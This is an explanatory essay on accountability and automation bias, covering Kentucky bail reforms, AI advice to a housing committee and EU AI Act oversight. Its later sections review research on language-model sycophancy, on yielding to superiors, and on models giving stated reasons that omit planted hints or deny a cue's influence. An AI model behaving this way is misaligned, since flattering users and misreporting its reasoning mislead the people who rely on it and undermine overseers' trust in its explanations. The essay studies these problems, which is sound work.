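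The law did require written reasons in narrower situations. Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), defendants who could not pay bail earned a $100 credit toward it for each day in jail. A court that denied someone release through this credit had to explain why in a written order, a requirement that remained in the statutes' 2025 text. Another section (2011) required written reasons for refusing release in certain drug cases. Neither requirement applied to every judge who set money bail against the recommendation.

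### Why a recommendation might change a decision

Albright asked whether the recommendations changed judges' decisions by giving them information or by changing what a mistake would cost them. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime will look careless. If she sets money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether he would have behaved well. Albright's model has judges weigh these costs. In simplified notation, a judge sets money bail when:

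pM > qD

Here p is the chance that the defendant will commit a crime or miss court if released without money bail, and M is how bad the resulting blame would be for the judge. The chance that money bail will keep him in jail is q, and D is how bad jailing him would be for the judge.

If q is 50 percent, D is 1 and M is 10, the judge will set money bail for anyone whose chance of misconduct is above 5 percent. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, M might fall to 5. Her threshold would then rise to 10 percent, and she would release more people even though she had learned nothing new about them.

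Having to give a reason could have the same effect. If M remains 10 but the nuisance of explaining a departure adds 0.5, the judge will set money bail only when 10p is greater than 0.5 + 0.5, so her threshold again rises to 10 percent. Albright's comparison can't separate the two effects because the recommendation and the duty to give a reason arrived together. In an abstract for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright writes that recommendations change "the cost of certain decisions," which would cover both. The nuisance was probably small, though, since a couple of words were enough as a reason.

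Judges may also have been obeying the law. Albright describes the release provisions as recommendations, but the statute said that the court "shall" release defendants who posed a low or moderate risk. A judge could still decide that a defendant posed a high risk, whatever his score. But an instruction from the legislature has an authority that advice from a company's AI model does not.

### How judges responded

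Albright compared how bail decisions changed for low- and moderate-risk defendants, who received the new recommendation, with how they changed for high-risk defendants, who did not. The data covered about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The table shows the main estimates, along with separate estimates for white and Black defendants from an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024). "Lenient bail" means release without having to pay.

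| Cases | Lenient bail before the law | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| All low- and moderate-risk defendants | 31% | 15 points |
| Misdemeanor charge and no risk factors | 66% | 14 to 15 points |
| White defendants | 31% | 17.5 points |
| Black defendants | 30% | 9.4 points |

The second row is the best evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges. Judges became more lenient even toward defendants who faced a minor charge and had no criminal record. These defendants were obviously low risk, so a "low risk" label should not have changed a judge's mind.

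Albright also compared defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk. After the law, a defendant who scored just below it was 13.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than one who scored just above it. Before the law, the gap was 6.1 points, partly because "moderate" sounds better than "high." The difference, 7.6 points, is the estimated effect of the recommendation in these borderline cases. Since 16 percent of defendants just above the cutoff received lenient bail, 7.6 points was an increase of almost half.

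That estimate is probably too high, because some judges were not hearing the risk levels before the law made them mandatory. Albright estimated that judges had used them in about 80 percent of cases, so the 2025 version puts the effect at 30 to 40 percent. The earlier gap of 6.1 points is also rather uncertain, because there were less than three months of data from before the law.

An increase of 15 points from 31 percent means that judges still departed from the recommendation in more than half of the cases it covered. Molyneaux cites a figure of two-thirds from Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the law. Having to give a reason will not stop judges who already want to disagree if the reason can be two words long.

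Stevenson found that the law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, presumably because many defendants who no longer had to pay could have paid anyway. The changes also faded as judges returned to their old habits, despite whatever protection from blame the recommendation gave them.

This law was meant to make judges follow the recommendations more often, so it may seem odd to count it as a case of automation bias. Kentucky's jails were full, and judges had been setting money bail for most defendants whom the state's own checklist rated as low or moderate risk. If an organization has good evidence that its staff lean too far in one direction, it can correct this by requiring reasons only for decisions in that direction. But the requirement works by making the other decision easier, not by making anyone consider both sides, so it would increase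 agreement with a bad recommendation just as well. Albright cites research on American immigration authorities, who released about half as many people after their algorithm stopped recommending release, although its risk predictions changed at the same time.

### Differences by race

Before the law, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterward, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to receive it, even though everyone in the comparison had the same recommendation. Albright estimated that the recommendation increased the chance of lenient bail by 8 points less for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores. Given the standard error, the plausible range is about 1 to 15 points.

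This happened mostly because judges differed from each other, not because individual judges treated Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the gap shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Black people made up less than 5 percent of defendants in more than half of Kentucky's counties, but more than 30 percent in a few. Judges with a higher share of Black defendants followed the recommendation less. The average response was 15 points, and it was about 4 points smaller for a judge whose share was 10 points higher.

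Stevenson's results were similar. Judges in areas with more white defendants became more lenient after the law, and racial disparities showed no change once Stevenson accounted for differing trends across courts. An earlier paper by Albright, from 2019, focused more on individual decisions. As Molyneaux summarizes, judges were more likely to override the recommendation for moderate-risk Black defendants than for moderate-risk white ones. Both findings can be true of the state as a whole even if most individual judges were consistent.

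It isn't clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests they may have expected the recommendation to give them less protection from political blame in racially mixed places. Kentucky's judges are elected, so they might have had to answer to voters if someone they released committed a violent crime. But the judges who responded less may also have been more experienced, faced more competitive elections, or seen more released defendants miss court in the past.

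Like favoritism on the housing committee, this disparity shows only in the pattern of decisions, because judges in different counties might have had equally respectable reasons for each override or release.

The judge also gave her reasons to an undemanding audience, the pretrial officer on the phone, who worked for the courts and had no apparent reason to cross-examine her. Her more demanding audience was the public, which would mostly hear about her decisions when someone she had released committed a crime, and she could easily guess what it wanted. She also heard the recommendation before settling on a view and gave her reasons only after deciding. None of these conditions resembles those that made people self-critical in Tetlock's experiments.

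### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The housing association could instead preserve a second opinion by hiding the AI model's recommendation until each member had recorded his own view. *Beyond AI advice* reports that combining independent human and AI judgments produces more accurate results than giving people AI advice. Suppose a member and a model each estimate the chance that a complaint is genuine, and each is typically off by 10 points. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two estimates will typically be off by about 7 points. If the member saw the model's estimate first and moved so close to it that their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would typically be off by about 9.5 points.

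The disadvantage is that the member has now committed himself. If he knows the chair will see his first answer and ask about it, he will be in much the same position as the people in the 1989 experiment who had to defend ratings they had already given. A member who has voted to uphold the complaint may read a sound recommendation to reject it mainly to find fault with it.

Committing to a view anonymously did not simplify people's thinking in that experiment, so the association could let members record a provisional view that the chair never sees and ask them to justify only the final ruling. It could also ask for a probability instead of a verdict, since someone who moves from 70 to 50 percent has less to explain than someone who changes his vote. But nobody seems to have tested either method with AI advice.

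The association could also separate the two jobs. One member would judge the case without AI advice, and if the model disagreed, a second member would see both opinions without knowing which was the model's. The second member would have no earlier position to defend and could not satisfy the chair just by agreeing with the model. This would take more time only when the first member and the model disagree. It would miss mistakes that both make, so the association would also have to check a random sample of cases where they agree.

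### Writing reasons before or after deciding

AI advice makes it a bigger problem when a form puts the verdict above the reasons. Someone who has just accepted a recommendation can take his reasons from the model's explanation, and he may not read that explanation very critically because he agrees with its conclusion. Putting the reasons first on the form would help only if he had to write them before seeing the explanation, since otherwise he could still copy them from it.

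The association could make copying less useful by asking for something the model didn't provide. For example, it could require each member to name the document in the file that counts most strongly against the ruling he is leaning toward. If he has to do this before seeing the recommendation, he must open the file. If he does it afterward, he must at least look for evidence that the recommendation is wrong. The students in Skitka's flight simulator often failed to do that, even though the evidence was on the screen.

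### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. The Act's high-risk category includes certain systems used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and the courts.

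Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organization has used a high-risk system's output to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they think the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the organization to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026, as the starting date for both articles. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main requirements for high-risk systems of this kind, including those on oversight, until as late as December 2, 2027. An organization's current obligations depend on the outcome of that proposal.

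Article 14 relies on the overseer's awareness and power to intervene. It doesn't create accountability in the sense used here, because the overseer doesn't have to justify anything to anyone. The power to intervene matters, since CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how automation bias can erode a user's meaningful control over a system. But the evidence that awareness helps is weak. Skitka's students knew that their aid made mistakes, and even overestimated how many, but still followed most of its bad advice. A warning about their own tendency to rely on the aid, which is the awareness Article 14 calls for, might have helped them, but the warning about errors in Axt and colleagues' attractiveness study did not make people fairer.

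Article 86 does create an audience, the person affected by the decision, but that person's views are largely known, because people will mostly ask for explanations of decisions that went against them. By the time they ask, the organization has committed itself, and the explanation may come from a lawyer or a complaints office rather than the person who decided. Tetlock's model would predict a defense of the decision. That can still be useful to the person affected, who can't contest the decision without knowing the grounds for it.

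People who know in advance that they may be asked to explain a decision could decide more carefully, but only if the request will reach them personally. They might also learn to avoid the decisions that bring the most requests. If tenants ask for explanations much more often than building managers do, a committee member can save himself trouble by ruling for tenants.

The association could reduce this temptation by having the member draft two short letters before he rules, one explaining to the tenant why the complaint failed and one explaining to the manager why it succeeded. He would then have to prepare for objections from both sides, much like the participants in Green's experiment who answered to two opposed audiences. He would have to draft the letters himself, because having an AI model write them could let him skip that preparation.

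## AI models that must justify their answers to evaluators

The housing association could also ask an AI model to rule on a complaint and give reasons, then let the chair question it as she would question a member. The model would probably be a large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its audience could be the user who reads its answer, the people or programs that scored its answers during training, or an auditor who tests it.

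Models' answers change with the audience, and some of the changes resemble those seen in people. But the resemblance is only in the text that models produce. Nobody has shown that a model dreads being evaluated or cares what an evaluator thinks of it. Words like "conformity" therefore describe a model's output here and don't explain it.

### How training can reward agreement

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then to imitate good responses to instructions (supervised fine-tuning). In a later stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better response from each of many pairs. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores from the reward model.

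RLHF can make an AI model sycophantic, meaning that it tends to tell users what they appear to believe or want to hear. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) points out that when a person only picks the better response, that one choice reflects many qualities, and that agreement with the user tends to correlate with apparent quality. The reward model can then learn to reward agreement itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies how this bias in the reward can increase a model's agreement with users.

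Suppose that evaluators pick the response that agrees with the user 55 percent of the time when two responses are otherwise equally good. A standard reward model turns this into a small advantage for agreement, ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. RLHF usually maximizes the reward minus a penalty for departing from the earlier model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result is:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(0.2/β)

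If the model used to agree half the time and β is 0.1, the odds of it agreeing rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it now agrees about 88 percent of the time. The evaluators' slight preference has given the model a strong tendency to agree. If β is 1, the model agrees only 55 percent of the time.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found early evidence for this explanation in 2023. In their study, both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic responses. But *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that most sycophancy was already present before models learned from such preferences. The researchers tested three small models whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. The tests covered pushback on factual answers, agreement with users' opinions, and personal advice.

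After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Even models that had only learned to predict text sided with the user's stated opinion 71 to 72 percent of the time, perhaps because text that opens with someone's opinions usually goes on to express similar ones.

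These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers trained them on comparisons without a separate reward model, so RLHF on a large commercial model might have more effect. Human approval could also have had an indirect effect, because developers often take their example responses from other models, which may already have gone through preference training. Still, changing how people compare responses would probably not remove sycophancy by itself.

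### When the model knows the user's opinion

People tend to shift their judgments toward the views of an audience when they know those views. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether six language models behave similarly. They asked the models 500 American survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Some prompts gave only the question, and others began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" or the equivalent for a progressive Democrat.

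The table shows how often the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans. In a separate test on the 30 most partisan questions, the researchers asked the models which answer the person wanted to hear. The last column gives the share of responses that named the answer typical of Democrats.

| Stated identity of the user | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) | User wants the Democratic answer (average) |
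|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

A single sentence, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side. But the sentence could also be read as a request for a conservative answer, and following a request isn't sycophancy.

Törnberg and Schimmel doubt that this explains everything, partly because the models that initially leaned furthest left also shifted the most to the right (a correlation of .80). But with only six models, that correlation falls just short of statistical significance, and a model that starts further left has more room to move right.

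Moral questions are closer to the housing association's work. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model saw each post twice, once as a stranger's story to evaluate and once as the user's own message. In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors to convict. A model called this highly unethical when a stranger had done it, but only noted that jurors should be impartial when the user had done it.

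Models often criticized the stranger but not the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 27.7 percent of its critical verdicts from users, GPT-5 40.6 percent and Llama 3.3 46.3 percent. Models were seldom harsher toward the user than toward the stranger (4.0 percent for Llama and never for Claude). Most became even more lenient when given information about the user's mood, with an increase of 17 to 25 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

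Part of this gap may come from the prompts. The researchers asked for an evaluation of the stranger but sent the user's post without any instructions. A friend hearing such a story might also offer sympathy unless asked for a verdict. A better comparison would ask for a verdict both times. Even so, if a tenant and a manager each described their dispute to the same model, each might think it had taken their side.

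Models don't always move toward the user's opinion. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked five families of models which of two groups to save from death. They added cues such as "I personally would prefer to save" one of the groups, then repeated the question with a cue for the other group. The cues changed the models' choices by an average of 15 percentage points, and by an average of 12.3 points in another test with everyday dilemmas.

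On the life-and-death questions, 17.7 percent of the statistically significant effects went against the cue. The models' written reasoning often described the cue as unfair or discriminatory. When models reasoned before answering, social pressure such as a user's preference had about 65 percent less effect on these questions. But three worked examples favoring one group became far more influential, apparently because the models treated them as evidence of what the task required. So even if the chair keeps her opinion out of the prompt, she could still reveal it by attaching her last three rulings as examples.

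### Pressure from a superior, a group or a client

Models also close a larger share of the gap when a disagreement is small. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) had eight models rate 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then presented an argument for a different rating. Models closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap when the new rating was one or two points away, but only 7 to 24 percent when it was at least four points away. A user who asks for a slightly milder ruling may therefore get a larger share of the change he wants than one who demands the opposite ruling. Some of this movement could be reasonable persuasion, though, because the models received an argument each time.

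In another experiment, Wang and Koch gave each model arguments from three copies of itself, which had been assigned positions to argue. Less capable models lost confidence steadily as more copies disagreed with them. More capable models generally held firm until all three disagreed, and even then they gave up their initial position in only 41.5 percent of cases, compared with 91.5 percent for the less capable models.

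*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. Nine models, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, estimated account balances for an auditor. The client's documents supported only half of its explanation for a low balance, so the evidence pointed to a particular figure. After a model reached that figure, it received a message in which the auditor's superior, a colleague or the client's chief financial officer called the figure too high or too low without giving new evidence.

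The six GPT and Claude models almost never moved toward the client's preferred figure. They lowered their estimates in 10 of 538 trials when the superior or colleague asked them to, and never when the client did. But they raised their estimates in 25 percent of trials when the superior called them too low, compared with 4 percent when they received a neutral request for confirmation. Claude Opus 5.5 raised its estimates in 2 percent of trials, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in 50 percent. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, usually followed the superior in either direction.

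In some trials, the client also hinted at a job for the auditor. The models referred the matter to someone more senior in 611 of 742 such trials, compared with 40 when the client added an irrelevant remark instead. The referrals were consistent with auditing rules, which treat such offers as a threat to independence.

These results suggest that the strongest current models can resist pressure when documents and professional rules support a particular answer. Auditing also has an accepted side to err on, since overstating a client's profits is usually worse than understating them. The models may have given way to requests for caution because the profession approves of caution. A dispute between a tenant and a manager has no agreed side to err on, so good results in auditing may not carry over to it.

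### Holding on to a planted position

People who have committed themselves to a position tend to defend it. Wang and Koch tested AI models for a similar tendency by inserting a rating that a model had not chosen and attributing it to the model's own previous answer, to the user or to another AI. GPT-4o favored the inserted rating over its original one in 91 percent of cases when the prompt called it the model's own answer, 44 percent when it was attributed to the user and 17 percent when it was attributed to another AI. The five newer models adopted a rating described as their own less often, in 12 to 42 percent of cases.

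When a model adopted the planted rating, the researchers then argued for the original one. GPT-4o kept the planted rating in 26 percent of these cases, GPT-5.4 in 27 percent and the older Qwen-2.5 in 86 percent. Wang and Koch compare this to commitment in people.

The comparison is weak because the source of the planted rating made no difference at this stage. For GPT-4o, about 24 percent of planted ratings survived whether the prompt had attributed them to the model, the user or another AI. If the models were defending a commitment, ratings described as their own should have survived more often. The researchers also repeated the planted rating alongside the counterargument, so it may have survived only because the repetition sometimes outweighed the argument. The test covered only cases where the planted rating had already worked, which probably included many dilemmas on which the model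 had no strong leaning.

There is also some evidence that AI models don't share the human tendency to put more into a failing course of action. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. All seven leaned away from this tendency, but the test had only five questions on it and the result was not conclusive. A model's training data may include a great deal about sunk costs, and the model has no past decision of its own to defend unless the prompt supplies one.

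### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model might reach a sound ruling but give reasons that had little to do with it. Researchers test for this by asking a question normally, then again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint changes the answer over many questions, they check whether the model's explanations mention it. For the housing association, the hint could be a note in the file that the chair finds this tenant tiresome. If adding the note leads the model to rule against the tenant, but the model cites only the plumber's log, its explanation leaves out something that affected the ruling.

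According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that some models justified biased answers with convincing but misleading reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by planting hints, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it. That same year, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues found misleading explanations even without planted hints.

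In their test of moral choices, Blandfort and colleagues asked models after each choice whether anything in the prompt had tried to influence them and, if so, whether it had worked. In 78 percent of the trials where a cue had significantly shifted a model's choices in the direction opposite to the one intended, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made any difference. DeepSeek was an exception, acknowledging the effect in 92 percent of its few such trials on the life-and-death questions.

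Most of the denials behind the 78 percent figure could be true. Suppose a cue in favor of saving younger people makes a model save older people 70 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. Out of every 70 choices to save older people, about 50 would probably have happened anyway, so a model that denied any influence after all 70 would be right about 71 percent of the time. The denials still show that a model can't reliably report when a cue has changed its answer.

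Researchers also test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer by removing the reasoning or replacing it with faulty reasoning. If the answer doesn't change, the model may have settled on it before writing any reasons. Haidt similarly argues that people often judge first and look for reasons afterward.

A model can explain its answer honestly even when the answer didn't depend on the written reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when models strongly favored an answer from the start, they mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Their explanations misrepresented how they reached an answer more often when their initial leaning was weak. If this holds for rulings, the association should be most suspicious of a model's reasons in close cases, where the chair would most want to read them.

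Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues argue in *Follow the Norm* (2026) that a model's reasons can be useful even if it produced them after reaching its answer. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a forum judges the explanation it receives, not the hidden process behind it. The researchers trained three models on rules of thumb that either followed or broke ordinary norms of fairness, then gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal a user's secret to his partner. Models trained on the norm-breaking rules gave more self-interested reasons, and prompt instructions could bring out or suppress such reasons.

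An auditor can therefore use the stated reasons to learn about a model's training and instructions. This information doesn't explain why the model ruled against a particular tenant, but the chair can still check whether the reasons are true and sufficient. If the model cites a visit from the plumber that never happened, the ruling is badly supported, whatever caused it.

Rewarding models for giving reasons that satisfy evaluators could make this checking harder. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) cites experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which training and prompting that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A chair who scores justifications by how convincing she finds them might get better-written justifications that contain more mistakes.

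### Evaluators whose views the prompt leaves out

Nobody seems to have tested Tetlock's main prediction directly on a language model, by telling it to expect an evaluator with unstated views and then scoring how well its reasons cover both sides. A few similar experiments measured something else.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 sessions in which four copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious. In some sessions, they told the models that university researchers were monitoring and evaluating the debate, without giving the researchers' opinions. In others, they told the models that nobody was watching, or that the audience was researchers who would not evaluate anything.

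Over a debate, the models' vocabulary became 24.9 percent more varied when university researchers were evaluating them and 20.6 percent more varied without observers, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase was 17.7 percent with an audience that was not evaluating them, reliably less than under evaluation. In a close reading, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo found the same positions and the same philosophical depth in every condition. The models under evaluation differed mainly in using more numbered lists and headings to organize their arguments. Varied vocabulary is not integrative complexity, and nothing in these results suggests that the evaluators made the models more even-handed.

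A model may also infer an evaluator's views when the prompt doesn't state them. When Törnberg and Schimmel gave no information about the user and asked the models to describe the user, 94 percent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also indicated 75 percent of the time that this person wanted the answer typical of Democrats, nearly as often as when the prompt mentioned a progressive Democrat. Adding that the user was a university researcher auditing AI hardly changed the models' answers. If the models were adapting to a presumed academic, they were effectively answering an audience with known views.

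The models' guesses are not very strong evidence of this. A model that favors the Democratic answer for other reasons might also name it as the answer the user wants. Researchers could separate these explanations by using questions on which a model's usual answer differs from what academics typically believe.

Questionnaires pose a similar problem, because the approved answer is often obvious. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) reports that older models gave more flattering answers about their personality once they had seen enough questions to infer that they were being evaluated. GPT-4's answers shifted by 1.2 times the standard deviation of people's answers.

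In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) greatly reduced this bias in nine models by having them choose between equally flattering statements. The association could similarly ask a model to compare two respectable grounds for a ruling, instead of asking it whether it has been fair.

### Why training differs from meeting a stranger

A committee member can't copy the opinion of a chair he has just met, but a model can learn its evaluators' preferences from the rewards it receives in training, even if no prompt mentions them. Suppose the evaluators favor building managers in 55 percent of otherwise equal comparisons. After 100 comparisons, the split might be 55 to 45, which could easily be luck, but after 10,000 it would be about 5,500 to 4,500, which is too uneven to be luck.

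Tetlock's participants expected a single conversation with a stranger. A model in training is evaluated repeatedly, so it is more like a long-serving employee who has learned what the boss likes. However, the model may never get a description of its evaluators, and it learns their preferences through small adjustments to the numbers that produce its text.

People and models may also think harder for different reasons. An unpredictable audience gives people a reason to put in more effort, but a developer can make a reasoning model do so without any audience. Kraishan found that longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the biases he tested, so an evaluator who only made a model reason for longer might do little to reduce them.

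Training on evaluators' approval could still push a model toward fairness if the evaluators disagree. If half favor managers and half favor tenants equally strongly, taking either side earns no advantage on average. This works only if the model can't tell who will score an answer. If tenants' complaints usually go to evaluators who favor tenants, training will reward the model for matching each group's views.

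Removing the reward for favoring one side doesn't by itself reward a model for considering both. A one-sided answer that pleases half the evaluators could earn the same average score as a balanced answer that mildly satisfies everyone. The balanced answer would score higher only if evaluators penalize an answer for ignoring their concerns more than they reward it for taking their side.

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small Llama model on political articles written from four perspectives, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. For some copies, a label stated each article's perspective. When tested with the label "unbiased," which had never appeared in training, these copies gave even-handed answers 64.8 percent of the time, compared with 49.8 percent for copies trained without labels. But the original model, without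 this training, scored 82.0 percent with the same "unbiased" instruction.

Training on opposed viewpoints without saying whose they were made the model considerably less balanced, probably because it learned to imitate slanted articles. The labels restored some of the lost balance, but only because they showed the model what the evaluator wanted. The model was therefore adapting to an audience with known views, in this case one that values balance. The experiment also used imitation instead of rewards, so it doesn't settle what a model would learn from evaluators who disagree.

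Developers can reward balance directly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a training method in which an AI judge compares each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing version and scores its slant from 1 to 5, with 3 as balanced. A separate helpfulness score discourages vague answers that move to the middle to avoid taking a position. However, if the judge always favors a 3, even when the facts support one side, the model is still answering to an audience whose view is known.

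Rewards for accuracy avoid this problem when someone can check the answer. In another experiment, Harris and colleagues trained copies of a model to judge whether a user's sum was correct, with evaluators who gave varying amounts of credit for agreeing with wrong answers. Some copies saw labels showing how easily the evaluator was swayed. When later told that the evaluator could not be swayed at all, these copies approved 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for copies trained without labels. The benefit was unreliable, since three of the nine copies trained with labels failed to learn the pattern.

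Rewarding a model for accuracy on some questions may not make it less sycophantic on others. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues tested had a final stage of training that rewarded correct answers to questions a program could check. Sycophancy rose in five of the six comparisons before and after this stage, mostly by small amounts. The largest increase was for OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions on topics such as politics and philosophy rose from 81.8 to 93.5 percent.

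A better experiment would train copies of one model on the same moral cases but reward them differently. One group would have evaluators who share an undisclosed preference for managers. Another would have evaluators who disagree with each other and whom the prompt doesn't identify. A third would earn rewards only for getting checkable facts right. Researchers would then test every copy on new cases with an evaluator who favors managers, one who favors tenants, one whose views the prompt doesn't reveal, or no evaluator.

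Readers who don't know which copy wrote which ruling should score the integrative complexity of the stated reasons. Researchers should also plant cues in the prompts to test whether those reasons leave out what changed the ruling. If the copies trained by like-minded evaluators increasingly favor managers as training goes on, even when the prompt reveals nobody's views, they have learned the evaluators' hidden preference. If the copies trained by evaluators who disagree give more complex reasons when they expect an evaluator whose views are unknown than when they expect none, and their rulings stay accurate where the facts are clear, that would be the first good evidence that an audience with unknown views can make a model more even-handed.
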